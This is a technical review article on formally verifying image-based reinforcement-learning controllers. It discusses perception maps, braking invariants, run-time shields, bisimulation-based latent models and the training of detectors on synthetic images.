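# Learning symbolic state from images to verify visual control policies

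## The problem of stating safety for a controller that sees only images

A visual policy is a learned controller that takes camera images as input and returns actions, such as how hard to brake. Researchers usually train one by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Formal verification uses computer-checked proofs to show that a system meets a requirement written in mathematics. It is hard to apply to visual policies because safety requirements for a vehicle or a robot concern positions, distances and speeds, while the policy receives only pixels. One remedy is to learn a function that recovers the physical quantities from the image, then base a proof or a run-time check on its output. Whether the resulting guarantee holds for a real vehicle depends heavily on how accurate that function is.

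### A distance in the rule, pixels in the input

A car that must stop before an obstacle satisfies its safety rule if its position x never exceeds the obstacle's position m, but an image-based controller does not receive these positions directly. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) analyses an emergency-braking benchmark in which two numbers describe the physical situation, the distance to the obstacle and the speed. The controller receives the speed and a camera frame of 32 by 32 pixels, which is much smaller than a real camera's image but still brings the input to 1,025 numbers in greyscale or 3,073 in colour.

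Nobody knows how to write "too close" as a formula over those pixels. The formula would have to be true of every image in which the obstacle is within braking distance, whatever the light or the obstacle's colour, and of no other image. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) discusses this as the grounding problem: a logical language needs a vocabulary of constants, predicates and functions, and a pixel array is "sub-symbolic", so it supplies none. A neural network trained to output the distance is itself a formula over pixels, but its correctness is in doubt, and there is no separate definition of the right answer for each image to check it against. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, call writing a formal specification for a perception component "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

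Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, propose placing the requirement on the whole vehicle instead. "Keep a minimum distance from any object" is easy to state precisely and mentions no learned component. This rule is usable, but it leaves open how to connect the distance to the pixels the controller sees.

### The basic terms

A policy is a rule that takes an input and returns an action or a probability for each action. It is usually learned in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives earlier rewards more weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the car, an action is an acceleration, and the reward might favour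 arriving soon. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), treats the images themselves as the states. This is a slight idealisation, since a single frame does not show how fast the car is going.

The symbolic state is the short list of named physical quantities that the safety rule needs. For the car, these are x, m and the speed v. The true state contains their actual values, while the perceived state contains the values that a perception map ψ computes from the image. A safety specification is a function that assigns each symbolic state a 1 for safe or a 0 for unsafe. For the car, it returns 1 exactly when x ≤ m.

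A plant model describes how the symbolic state changes under each action (the "plant" is the machine under control). *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) gives one for a car approaching a stop sign at position m. Position changes at rate v, speed changes at rate a, and the car never rolls backwards. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses a new a, either braking with deceleration b or accelerating at A.

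The reachable set contains every state the system can reach from its starting states. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, build this set one step at a time. For each starting state and each action the policy might choose there, they collect every next state that a worst-case plant model allows, then repeat the process from the states they collected. A policy is safe if the reachable set contains no unsafe states.

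Carrying that out for unlimited time is rarely possible, so proofs look for an invariant instead. This is a condition that holds at the start, that every permitted step preserves, and that implies safety. The rule x ≤ m will not do as its own invariant: a car one metre short of the sign at 20 metres per second obeys the rule, and no ordinary brake can keep it obeying. The condition that works in the stop-sign example is

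v² ≤ 2b(m − x),

which means that the remaining distance is at least the stopping distance v²/2b. It implies x ≤ m, because v² cannot be negative. Braking preserves it, because both sides then shrink at the same rate. Accelerating preserves it only if the car could still stop after T seconds at full acceleration, and that works out as

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(AT² + 2Tv).

The right-hand side is 2b times the total distance the car would cover if it accelerated for one interval and then braked to a stop from its new, higher speed. Suppose b is 5 and A is 2 metres per second squared, T is a tenth of a second, and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. It needs 40 metres to stop, and may accelerate for one more interval only if it has at least 42.8 metres left.

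### Proof and testing

Seshia and colleagues describe a verifier as a tool that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run that breaks the property. Testing also produces counterexamples, often with little computation. Dreossi and colleagues simulated a car that had to steer around a disabled vehicle and some traffic cones. The car used a neural network to estimate its distance to the cones and started changing lanes at 15 metres. Their tool varied the positions and orientations of the objects, the disabled vehicle's colour, and the moving car's cruising speed and reaction time. The tests showed that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, which made the car change lanes too late and crash.

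They would have learned much less from finding no crash. If 1,000 independent random trials all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, which is far too high for a manoeuvre that cars perform every day. Fulton and colleagues argue that a purely statistical case for self-driving cars would need an unrealistic amount of driving, and that engineers would have to start again after even a slight change to the system. Hunt and colleagues want guarantees that always hold, even for events of probability zero, and no finite number of trials can provide them.

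Akinwande and colleagues use both methods on the braking benchmark. They divide the starting states, which range from 0 to 60 metres and from 0 to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. They simulate sampled starting states from each cell, and a confirmed crash shows that the cell is unsafe. For the remaining cells, they compute an over-approximation of the reachable set, which contains every reachable state and may include others. If this set contains no unsafe states, the whole cell is safe. They also work backwards from the unsafe states to the states that could lead there. With the greyscale camera model, they found crashes in 3,464 cells and proved the other 6,536 safe, which took 1,043 hours of computing on graphics processors.

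An earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided, and all but one of them turned out to be safe, so a failed proof is weak evidence of danger. The crashes are also a poor measure of how well the controller interprets images, because many of them are unavoidable. A quick calculation from the benchmark's maximum braking deceleration of 7.93 metres per second squared shows that the car would crash from about 31% of the starting states even if it braked fully from the first instant.

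A safety proof applies only to the model it assumes. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), write that verification gives high confidence "but only if reality matches the verified model". If the road is icy and b is really 3, the stop-sign proof is still mathematically correct, but the car passes the sign.

### Verifying a policy and guarding one

The braking result applies only to one particular controller. To obtain it, a verifier has to bound the neural network's output for every input in a set. Any further training changes the network, which would then have to be verified again. Anderson and colleagues consider such repeated verification inside a learning loop computationally infeasible.

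A guard, also called a shield or a monitor, is a run-time check that replaces any action it cannot show to be safe. In the form that Anderson and colleagues give, the network proposes an action, and the guard checks whether every next state that the worst-case model allows is inside the invariant. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, a simple backup policy with its own safety proof acts instead. For the car, the network may propose any action, but an acceleration goes through only when the inequality for accelerating holds, and otherwise the car brakes. The proof concerns only the inequality and the brake, so it holds even if the network is untrained, badly trained or still learning.

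*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that implements shielding as a filter on the list of actions. The software computes the risk of every state-action pair from a model and a safety property, then gives the learner a mask at each step showing which actions are allowed.

In exchange, the guard needs the state at the moment of decision. Suppose the car from before is actually 41 metres from the sign at 20 metres per second, but ψ reports 45. The guard compares 45 with 42.8 and allows the acceleration, which would be safe if the distance really were 45 metres. A tenth of a second later, the car has 39.0 metres left and needs 40.8 to stop, so it passes the sign by almost two metres. If it had braked at once, it would have stopped a metre short of the sign.

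Noise makes this problem worse than a one-off misreading. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) studies guards for TaxiNet, a benchmark in which a network estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. A single noisy observation can fit several positions that need different steering corrections. A guard that used only the current observation could reduce failures only by blocking almost all actions. Guards that tracked past observations did better, but under one model of the perception noise, the best of them still failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in another 21.5% at one of its settings.

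### From image to state, or from state to image

Images can be linked to symbolic states in two ways, each suited to a different job. A guard runs inside the vehicle and receives images, so it needs the perception map ψ from image to state. The guarantee then depends on a claim about ψ, for instance that the perceived position is always within a distance ε of the true one.

A verifier that works before deployment instead starts from a set of states and must determine which images the camera could produce there, since the policy's action depends on the image. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a function g(s, z), where s is the physical state and z is anything else that affects the image, such as lighting and weather. Connecting g to the policy and the policy to the plant model gives a loop that maps a state to the next state, with the image as an intermediate step. Akinwande and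 colleagues point out that verification methods for controllers that read the state directly then apply to this loop.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that passing a set of states through an image-sized network adds over-approximation error at every layer. It limits this error by using a learned model that produces exactly one image per state. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model omits the scene variation that makes the problem hard, and they keep a few physical conditions as ranges for the verifier to cover. Their objection seems right for a car that has to drive at dusk. However, their guarantee holds for a learned substitute for the camera, trained on simulated frames, and no formal result links the substitute to the camera it replaces.

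The two functions are not simply inverses, because one state produces many images as the light changes, and a blurred image may fit many states. They are also less independent than their separate roles suggest. The claim that ψ is never wrong by more than ε covers every image the camera can produce, so proving it, rather than only testing it on examples, requires some description of those images. That description brings back the need for a model of the camera.

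Both routes still need a symbolic state. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) certifies controllers that never have full access to the state, but lists as a limitation that the verification still needs an underlying state and a model of how it evolves.

### How the missing link became a research problem

Early work on proof-based guards for learning systems, known as formally constrained reinforcement learning, did not face this problem. Fulton and Platzer derived their guard from a computer-checked proof about a car's motion, and assumed that the learner "can directly observe the entire state". That assumption is easy to satisfy in a simulator, because the program that draws the scene already stores every position. Hunt and colleagues cite the assumption as a main reason existing methods applied poorly to the real world, where a system must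 infer the state through imperfect perception.

Fulton and colleagues had already listed this gap first among the open challenges in a 2019 workshop paper. They wrote that verification methods for physical systems assume that a symbolic description of the world is available in advance, that someone has modelled how every agent decides, and that the equations of motion are accurate. They object to the first assumption using the stop sign example again. A real car does not receive m as an input, so the system has to infer from its sensors that m is the place to stop, and a guard built on the stopping formula is only as reliable as that inference.

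They also sketched a partial answer, a system called FOSSIL, which found safety-relevant objects in the Atari game Road Runner by matching stored picture templates against the screen. The policy still received the full image, because some things that affect the score, such as bird seed, are irrelevant to safety and need not appear in the symbolic state. They left open how to ensure that the template matching was reliable, remarking that it is difficult to say in general what makes a vision system correct. The following year, VSRL replaced the templates with a trained object detector and made the detector's accuracy an explicit assumption of its safety theorem.

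## What the symbolic state must contain

A perception map can estimate only the quantities in the symbolic state. VSRL defines safety over the positions of the safety-relevant objects, and Hunt and colleagues take the list of those objects as given. Better training of ψ will not fix an error in that list. Before training, an engineer can therefore check whether safety can be defined on the state, whether the state is complete (it covers everything that can cause harm), and whether its values can be recovered from the sensors. These requirements conflict, because each variable added to make the safety rule easier to write must also be recovered from the sensors.

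### Definability

Each physical situation w has a symbolic state σ(w). Safety is definable on the symbolic state if any two situations w₁ and w₂ with σ(w₁) = σ(w₂) are either both safe or both unsafe. If two situations share a symbolic state but only one is safe, every rule that uses only the symbolic state misjudges one of them, even with perfect perception.

For the car and the stop sign, the positions x and m are enough to define the rule x ≤ m. To check actions, a guard also needs the speed v, because the state must distinguish situations in which the same action leads to different outcomes. The car from before, one metre short of the sign at 20 metres per second, has the same x and m as a car parked there, but only the parked car can keep obeying the rule.

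The same argument applies to the road surface. If ice reduces the braking deceleration from 5 to 3 metres per second squared, the car's 40-metre stopping distance grows to almost 67 metres, yet x, m and v are the same as on a dry road. An engineer could add grip to the state, but then a sensor would have to measure grip before the car brakes, and black ice is hard to see. Alternatively, the engineer could assume a deceleration of 3 everywhere. Safety can then be defined from x, m and v again, but the car has to leave almost 67 metres on dry roads too.

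### Completeness

Suppose the list of objects contains only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and a ladder has fallen off a truck onto the road. The symbolic state is the same with or without the ladder, so the rule marks both roads as safe. This is another failure of definability, but it is harder to find. We can check a state against a written rule by reading the rule and looking for variables the state lacks. Completeness depends on the harms the rule was supposed to prevent, and no full list of those exists.

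VSRL's proof helps little here because it assumes only that the reported position of each listed object is within ε of the true one. The ladder is not on the list, so the assumption and the safety theorem can both hold while the car drives into it. The detector does not help either, since Hunt and colleagues train it on pictures of the safety-critical objects, and it locates only the centres of objects it has classes for.

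A partial remedy is to use variables that name no class, such as the distance to the nearest solid thing in the lane. Seshia and colleagues' rule, which requires a minimum distance from any object, has this form. Some driving systems similarly forecast which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied. In *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) include several of these systems in a survey of world models, which are learned models that predict future observations. They say these systems preserve the physical context but object that the predictions come from black-box mechanisms.

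Dropping the classes also discards information the plant model could use. A pedestrian may step sideways, so a guard that cannot distinguish pedestrians from bollards has to treat every bollard as a possible pedestrian. A vehicle that brakes as hard for a plastic bag as for a concrete block risks a collision from behind. An open manhole is a hazard even though it is not a solid object. Naming more classes may be the better choice where the hazards are well known. It adds little run-time computation, since VSRL's safety check grows only linearly with the number of object types, so most of the work is in collecting images and modelling how each type moves.

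### Recoverability

If two states s₁ and s₂ can produce the same image, perhaps under different lighting, ψ must give the same output for both. By the triangle inequality, that output is wrong by at least half the distance between s₁ and s₂ for at least one of them. Training therefore cannot reduce the error bound ε below half the largest distance between two states that share an image.

Suppose a camera sees two tail lights at its own height on a dark road. Lights 0.75 metres apart at a distance of 20 metres appear at the same pixels as lights 1.5 metres apart at 40 metres. If brightness doesn't distinguish the two cases, the single estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 30 metres, so ε must be at least 10 metres. A perception module could instead report both distances and let the guard act on the shorter one.

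Some ambiguity in the images is harmless. On a long, uniform taxiway, an aircraft's camera may capture the same image at many points along the centreline, so the distance travelled cannot be recovered from the image. The engineer can leave that distance out of the state if the rule only concerns staying near the centreline.

A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van is a harder case. Pedestrians are on the list of objects and the detector can recognise them, but this one is not visible in the image. VSRL assumes that the position of every listed object can be extracted from the image, which is false here. The image does show where the camera's view is blocked, so the state could include the distance d to the nearest point from which somebody might emerge. Treating that point as an obstacle gives v² ≤ 2bd, where v is the car's speed and b is its braking deceleration. If b is 5 metres per second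 squared and the van's corner is 10 metres ahead, the car may travel at up to 10 metres per second. But d shrinks to zero as the car reaches the corner, so the rule, taken literally, would stop the car beside every parked van. A usable version needs limits on how fast people step out and how close to the lane they can stand unseen, and these must be assumed because the image does not provide them.

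If the camera saw the pedestrian walk behind the van, the perception map can still account for them, but it needs earlier images as well as the current one. Fulton and colleagues list object permanence, the principle that things continue to exist while out of sight, among the properties that a vision system for vehicles should satisfy. A pedestrian who walks at up to 2 metres per second is within 4 metres of their last known position two seconds after disappearing. Earlier images don't help with a pedestrian who was already behind the van when the car arrived.

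Measuring velocity also requires either a sequence of images or another instrument. In their experiments with moving point masses, Hunt and colleagues assume separate sensors for the agent's velocity and heading, and extract only positions from the image. This is reasonable for a car, which has a speedometer, but the speedometer doesn't measure the speed of a cyclist who is about to cross. That speed has to come from radar, successive frames, or a worst-case limit in the plant model.

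In *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) take the last approach. Their model receives two consecutive estimated states and computes velocity from the difference. They assume that the variables they want are identifiable from a sequence of images.

Estimating velocity from the difference between two positions magnifies position errors. If each position is within ε of the truth and the frames are Δt seconds apart, the velocity can be wrong by up to 2ε/Δt. With ε = 0.25 metres and Δt = 0.1 seconds, that is 5 metres per second. Comparing frames one second apart reduces the maximum error to 0.5 metres per second, but the result is the average velocity over that second. If a car has been braking at 5 metres per second squared throughout, its current speed is 2.5 metres per second below that average.

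### Bisimulation

When the variables are chosen by hand, they cover a factor such as ice only if someone thought of it. The alternative is to learn from data which situations need separate states. Bisimulation is an exact criterion for deciding this.

Give each state of a Markov decision process a set of labels, which are yes-or-no facts such as "unsafe". A bisimulation is an equivalence relation on states under which any two equivalent states

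- have the same labels,
- earn the same reward for each action, and
- for each action, have the same probability of moving into each class of equivalent states.

A user who cares only about safety can drop the condition on rewards.

A car at 0 metres with a sign at 50 is bisimilar to a car at 100 metres with a sign at 150, provided that their speeds are equal and the labels depend only on passing the sign. The gap m − x between car and sign can therefore replace the two positions. The parked car and the moving car one metre before the sign are not bisimilar, because their labels agree now but only the parked car stays safe under braking. Bisimilarity therefore covers both parts of definability, the present label and the consequences of each action.

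Exact equality is too strict for measured quantities, since two cars whose speeds differ by a hundredth of a metre per second may never count as equivalent. Researchers therefore use a bisimulation distance. For a fixed policy and safety labels only, the distance between two states is 1 if their labels differ. Otherwise it is the discount factor γ times the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions, which is the least average distance needed to move probability from one distribution to the other. That average is itself measured in bisimulation distance, so the definition is recursive. In a deterministic system, two states whose labels first differ k steps from now are γᵏ apart. If γ is 0.99 and one state leads to a crash in 100 steps while the other never does, they are about 0.37 apart.

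### Latent models with a measured gap

Computing this distance for a continuous environment is usually intractable. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) bounds its average instead. The method trains an encoder φ that maps each original state to one of finitely many latent states, which are internal codes learned during training. The latent states form a small decision process with its own transition probabilities P̄ and rewards R̄. The distilled policy, a simplified copy of the original policy, can run in both the environment and this small decision process.

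Two losses measure how far the small model is from the environment:

L_R = E | R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a) |

L_P = E D( φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a) )

E averages over the states and actions that occur when the distilled policy runs in the real environment. L_R is the average error in predicted reward. In L_P, φP is the distribution obtained by taking a real step and encoding the result, and D compares it with the distribution that the latent model predicts for that step. With finitely many latent states, D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of latent states.

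For safety labels, the average bisimulation distance between a state and its code is at most

γ L_P / (1 − γ).

The same expression bounds the average difference between the real system's and the latent model's probabilities of eventually reaching an unsafe state, with later failures discounted. A model checker, a program that computes such probabilities exactly for finite models, can therefore analyze the latent model, and the bound limits how far its results can be, on average, from the real probabilities.

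Nobody knows the environment's real transition probabilities, so L_P has to be estimated. Delgrange and colleagues run the distilled policy for T steps. At each step they record the probability that the latent model gave to everything other than what happened, and they average the results. If

T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2τ²),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the average is within τ of a quantity that L_P cannot exceed. Such a guarantee is called probably approximately correct: "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to τ. Their experiments use τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, for which the formula asks for about 33,400 steps.

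The 2021 method trains the encoder as a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and learns to reconstruct the input from it. Training reduces a stand-in for L_P, so it may not reduce L_P itself. The encoder also tends to collapse, mapping nearly every input to the same few codes. On Cart Pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, ordinary sampling of the training data left only two codes in use. A state with so few codes can define almost nothing beyond any labels stored separately. To counter this, the method samples rare codes more often and gradually changes the weights of the training terms.

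In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) put L_R and L_P directly into the training objective, along with a reconstruction error and a term that pulls the latent model's long-run behaviour towards that of the original policy. They report no collapse, and distillation up to ten times faster. Below are their results for the best model on each of five standard control tasks.

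| Task | Numbers in the input | Latent states | Upper bound on L_P | Discounted failure probability in the latent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 4 | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 |

The latent failure probabilities are low, but the bound does not show that the real ones are. It multiplies the loss by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for the table's γ = 0.99, so even the smallest loss gives a bound of 13 on the difference between the real and latent failure probabilities. Since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, the bound is informative only if L_P is below about 0.01.

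The true losses may be much smaller than the measured ones, but a guarantee has to rest on losses that can be measured. The estimate penalises randomness even when the model is right. For example, a perfect model of a fair coin has an estimated loss of one half, because it always gives half its probability to the side that did not come up. Delgrange and colleagues point out this sensitivity themselves.

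Averages also give weak protection against rare events, and under a good policy the states just before a crash are rare. A second bound, for two real states that share a code, multiplies the first by 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ(s) is the long-run share of time that the policy spends in s. If one of the two states occurs once in 10,000 steps, the second bound is at least 10,000 times looser than the first.

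### What still needs a label

Both papers assume that the encoder preserves the labels, and they ensure this by computing the labels with a known function of the original state and copying them into reserved bits of each latent state. The network determines only the remaining bits, so the models do not learn what "unsafe" means. On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the unsafe label depends on position or angle, which the program can read from its input because the input is a short list of exact numbers.

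With a camera, the system would have to infer the label from the image, so it would again need a perception map, but one that outputs a single bit. Labelling images as safe or unsafe is less work than marking the position of every object, but it gives a guard less information. If a position is wrong by at most half a metre, the guard can keep half a metre of extra distance, but it has no comparable margin for a wrong bit.

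A learned state may also leave out the ladder. If the labelling function covers only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, hitting the ladder changes no label. It changes the reward only if the reward penalises such collisions and the training runs include some. The reconstruction term favours keeping whatever is visible, but roughly in proportion to its effect on the image. In a frame of 32 by 32 pixels, a distant ladder might cover 4 pixels out of 1,024, so using one of the encoder's few bits to represent it would reduce the reconstruction error very little.

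### Latents that correspond to physical quantities

Even a latent state that contains the ladder may be useless for writing a rule. Neural networks tend to spread each feature over many latent variables, so no single variable represents "distance to the obstacle". Akinwande and colleagues point out that, as a result, people can't tell which real conditions a guarantee over a set of ordinary latents covers, so their camera model uses latents tied to physical quantities.

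Peper and colleagues give a formal definition of the property they want. Let dyn be the model's update from one latent state z to the next, and let dyn_phys be the true physical update. The model is physically interpretable if there is a function v from latent states to physical states such that

v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z)) for every z.

Updating the latent state and then reading the physical state from it gives the same result as reading the physical state first and then updating that. VSRL's proof requires a looser condition of the same kind, correctness up to simulation.

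The equation alone is too weak for a safety argument. A function v that mapped every latent state to the same parked car would satisfy it, since a parked car stays parked. A guard also needs the physical state read from an image to be correct. Mao and colleagues state this goal as minimizing the average squared error between the estimated and true states. This is much weaker than VSRL's assumption, because a map with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong on a few images.

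The researchers train the model with weak labels instead of exact ones. Each label is a set of 50 samples from a distribution whose centre is near the true value. If a position ranges over 60 metres and the weakness setting is 10%, the centre can be up to 3 metres off. The model is given the form of the equations of motion and learns parameters such as the mass of the pole. The researchers test the method on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Donkey Car, a small autonomous racing platform. The most accurate version overall first compresses the image into discrete codes and then extracts physical quantities from them. The learned parameters came close to the true ones on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the true parameters for Donkey Car are unknown. The results are encouraging, but the researchers made the weak labels by adding noise to exact states, so they have not yet shown how the method handles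 the errors of a real GPS or radar.

Peper and colleagues tested a related shortcut for velocity. They labelled only positions and angles, then added velocities computed from those labels. This improved predictions at every horizon on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Labels for quantities visible in a single frame can therefore partly replace labels for hidden ones such as velocity. They also write that guarantees will require quantifying the gap between a world model and the real world, which they leave as an open problem.

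In both projects, people still choose the physical variables. Mao and colleagues state that whatever the equations omit, such as background motion, unmodelled friction and moving objects, goes into a separate visual part of the latent state. A pedestrian whom nobody modelled may still be represented there, because the decoder needs that information to redraw the image. But the information has no name, is not constrained by the equations of motion, and cannot be used in a safety rule.

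### Names or learned codes

Named variables seem better for a guard. An engineer can write x ≤ m, a colleague can point out that the rule ignores ice, and a proof assistant can work with the result. Learned codes may keep information that nobody thought to name, but a safety rule needs labels, which bring back most of the original problem. The measured bounds are also far from useful, even on tasks with eight inputs or fewer.

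Bisimulation can still help test a hand-chosen state. An engineer can search recorded drives for two moments with the same symbolic state and the same action, but whose outcomes the plant model cannot both explain. If one car slowed much less than the other under full braking, that would show that the state omits grip or that the braking assumed in the model is too strong. The search will not reveal that the state omits the ladder, because the ladder has no effect on how the car moves until the car hits it.

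## Training the perception map on synthetic images

The perception map ψ learns to estimate the quantities in the symbolic state from images labelled with their true values. Researchers often generate these images with a program. The program sets the position of every object before it draws the picture, so nobody has to label the image afterwards. Researchers also don't have to stage dangerous situations, such as a car driving at a pedestrian, to photograph them. But ψ can be much less accurate on images from a real camera. In several recent studies, errors were between 2.5 and 5 times as large on real images as on synthetic ones, and in another the estimates from real images were useless.

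### The price of a real label

Son, Lee and colleagues (*From Simulation to the Real-World*, 2026) needed the position and orientation of strawberries on a working farm so that a robot could pick them. They put a printed checkerboard near each plant, filmed it, worked out the camera's position from the checkerboard, reconstructed the scene in three dimensions and drew a box around each berry by hand. The reconstruction failed for 21 of their 120 video sequences. The rest gave 12,040 images with 16,037 labelled berries, all from one farm, and the error in the hand-drawn boxes is unknown. A simulated farm gave them 35,118 images with 127,910 labelled berries, without anyone having to draw boxes.

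Some targets have almost no labeled real images. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) study how to estimate a spacecraft's pose (its position and orientation) from camera images. Reliable pose labels for this task are available only for rendered images.

Reinforcement learning gives another reason to train on synthetic images, because the guard needs ψ from the agent's first action. Hunt and colleagues therefore train ψ beforehand, without acting in the environment. Letting the agent collide with things to collect labelled images of collisions would defeat the guard's purpose.

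### The VSRL detector

Hunt and colleagues start from one picture of each safety-relevant object and one background picture. A program pastes the objects onto the background at random positions, with random rotations and left-right flips, and records the position of each object's centre. It makes new images for every batch of 32.

The detector follows CenterNet, an earlier design that represents each object by its centre point. It begins with a shortened ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers. Hunt and colleagues keep only the layers up to the end of the first residual block (a group of layers that adds its input to its output), because their environments are visually simple. These layers take a greyscale image and return a grid with a quarter of its height and width, so each cell covers a block of 4 by 4 pixels.

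Two small layers then process the grid. For each of the N object classes, one produces a heatmap of the probability that an object of that class is centred in each cell. The other produces two offsets per cell, which locate the centre more precisely within the block. An image of H by W pixels therefore becomes an array of size ⌊H/4⌋ × ⌊W/4⌋ × (N + 2). CenterNet also predicts the size of each object, but VSRL omits this because its objects never change size.

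Suppose the image is 80 by 80 pixels, so that each heatmap has 20 by 20 cells, and the heatmap for obstacles has these values around its highest point:

| | Column 6 | Column 7 | Column 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 11 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Row 12 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Row 13 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The detector keeps a cell only if its value is at least 0.5 and is also the largest in the 3 by 3 block around it. The cell with 0.57 passes the threshold but has a neighbour with 0.91, so only row 12, column 7 remains. If the offsets there are 1.5 and 2.25, the centre in image coordinates, counting from zero, is

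i′ = 12 × 4 + 1.5 = 49.5

j′ = 7 × 4 + 2.25 = 30.25.

If the image shows the scene from above and each pixel covers 0.1 metres, the obstacle is 4.95 metres from the top edge and about 3.03 metres from the left. Picking the next cell by mistake, with the same offsets, would move the estimated position by 0.4 metres, which exceeds an error bound ε of 0.25 metres.

Peak picking can also miss an object that is close to another of the same class. If their centres fall in neighbouring cells, the detector drops the one with the lower value, even when both values are close to 1. The guard cannot check an obstacle missing from its list. Centres at least 8 pixels apart along one axis always have a cell between them. Objects of different classes don't interfere with each other, since each class has its own heatmap.

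During training, the target heatmap has the value 1 at each object's centre and falls off around it like a bell curve. (The preprint's pseudocode gives a normalised curve, whose peak would always be below 1, so the working code presumably rescales it.) The detector learns by reducing a focal loss, which for a predicted probability p and a target value y is

−(1 − p)² log p at a centre, and

−(1 − y)⁴ p² log(1 − p) everywhere else.

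Hunt and colleagues sum this over all cells and divide by the number of objects in the image. They add the mean squared error of the offsets with equal weight.

Without the factors in front of the logarithms, this would be the usual cross-entropy loss, which suits the problem badly. With one obstacle in a 20 by 20 heatmap, 399 of the 400 cells contain no centre, so a network that predicted no centre in any cell would be nearly always right. The factors give more weight to the cells that the network gets wrong. A centre with p = 0.1 adds about 1,770 times as much to the loss as a centre with p = 0.9, compared with 22 times under cross-entropy. The factor (1 − y)⁴ reduces the penalty for near misses, so a cell beside the centre with y = 0.8 has 0.0016 times the weight of a distant cell.

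After every 20,000 training images, Hunt and colleagues compute the loss on 5,000 new ones. They divide the learning rate by ten if the loss does not improve for ten such rounds, and keep the version with the lowest loss.

In FOSSIL, Fulton and colleagues used quality-aware template matching, which also scores how distinctive each match is. Matching against stored pictures works well in an Atari game, which draws its car with nearly the same pixels every time. It works less well when the object turns. The VSRL detector, by contrast, trains on rotated copies of its one picture.

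### Pasted pictures, simulators and geometric renderers

Pasting needs no three-dimensional model and almost no preparation. It works for VSRL's test environments because they are flat drawings with objects of fixed size. A real car looks four times as wide at 10 metres as at 40, casts a shadow and hides whatever is behind it. With pasted pictures, somebody has to program each of these effects separately.

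A simulator computes perspective and occlusion from a model of the scene. CARLA is a widely used simulator for road traffic, and X-Plane is a flight simulator whose scenes include runway approaches. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) used Gazebo, a robotics simulator, to imitate an aircraft following the centreline of a taxiway. They placed a small wheeled robot at random on the simulated taxiway and saved each camera image with the robot's true position and angle. They used the 5,500 images to train, calibrate and test a single network, so its test images came from the same simulator as its training images.

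Editing a simulated image can make its label wrong. Scarbro and colleagues flip half their training images left to right, a common way to add variety. On a taxiway, this turns a view from the left of the centreline into a view from the right, so the program must swap the label too. VSRL avoids this problem if it flips each object before pasting it, because the object's centre then stays where the program put it.

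Simulators also reproduce geometry more accurately than lighting. SPEED+, a benchmark for spacecraft pose estimation, contains about 60,000 rendered images and 9,500 photographs of a physical model of the same spacecraft. Dolgov (2026) points out in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* that distances and poses match between the two sets, but that the renderer shades foil and metal with a fast approximate formula. The photographs contain glaring reflections, hard shadows and overexposed pixels that the renderings lack.

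A third kind of generator computes only which pixels a known shape should cover, given the camera's focal length and position, and doesn't model appearance. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, built one for flat targets such as road signs. The corners in its images were within about 3 pixels of those in real camera images. This is a much more precise claim than "the simulator looks realistic", but it holds for black-and-white images of a flat object whose exact shape is known, and nobody has such a description of a pedestrian.

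### Domain randomization

In 2017, Tobin and colleagues argued that synthetic images don't need to be realistic if they are varied enough. If a program widely randomizes colours, shapes, sizes and positions, the network should process a real scene as one more variation. *CNN-Based Camera Pose Estimation and Localisation of Scan Images* (Oh, Loh and colleagues, 2025) recounts that crude renderings like these were enough to teach a robot arm to pick objects in a crowded room.

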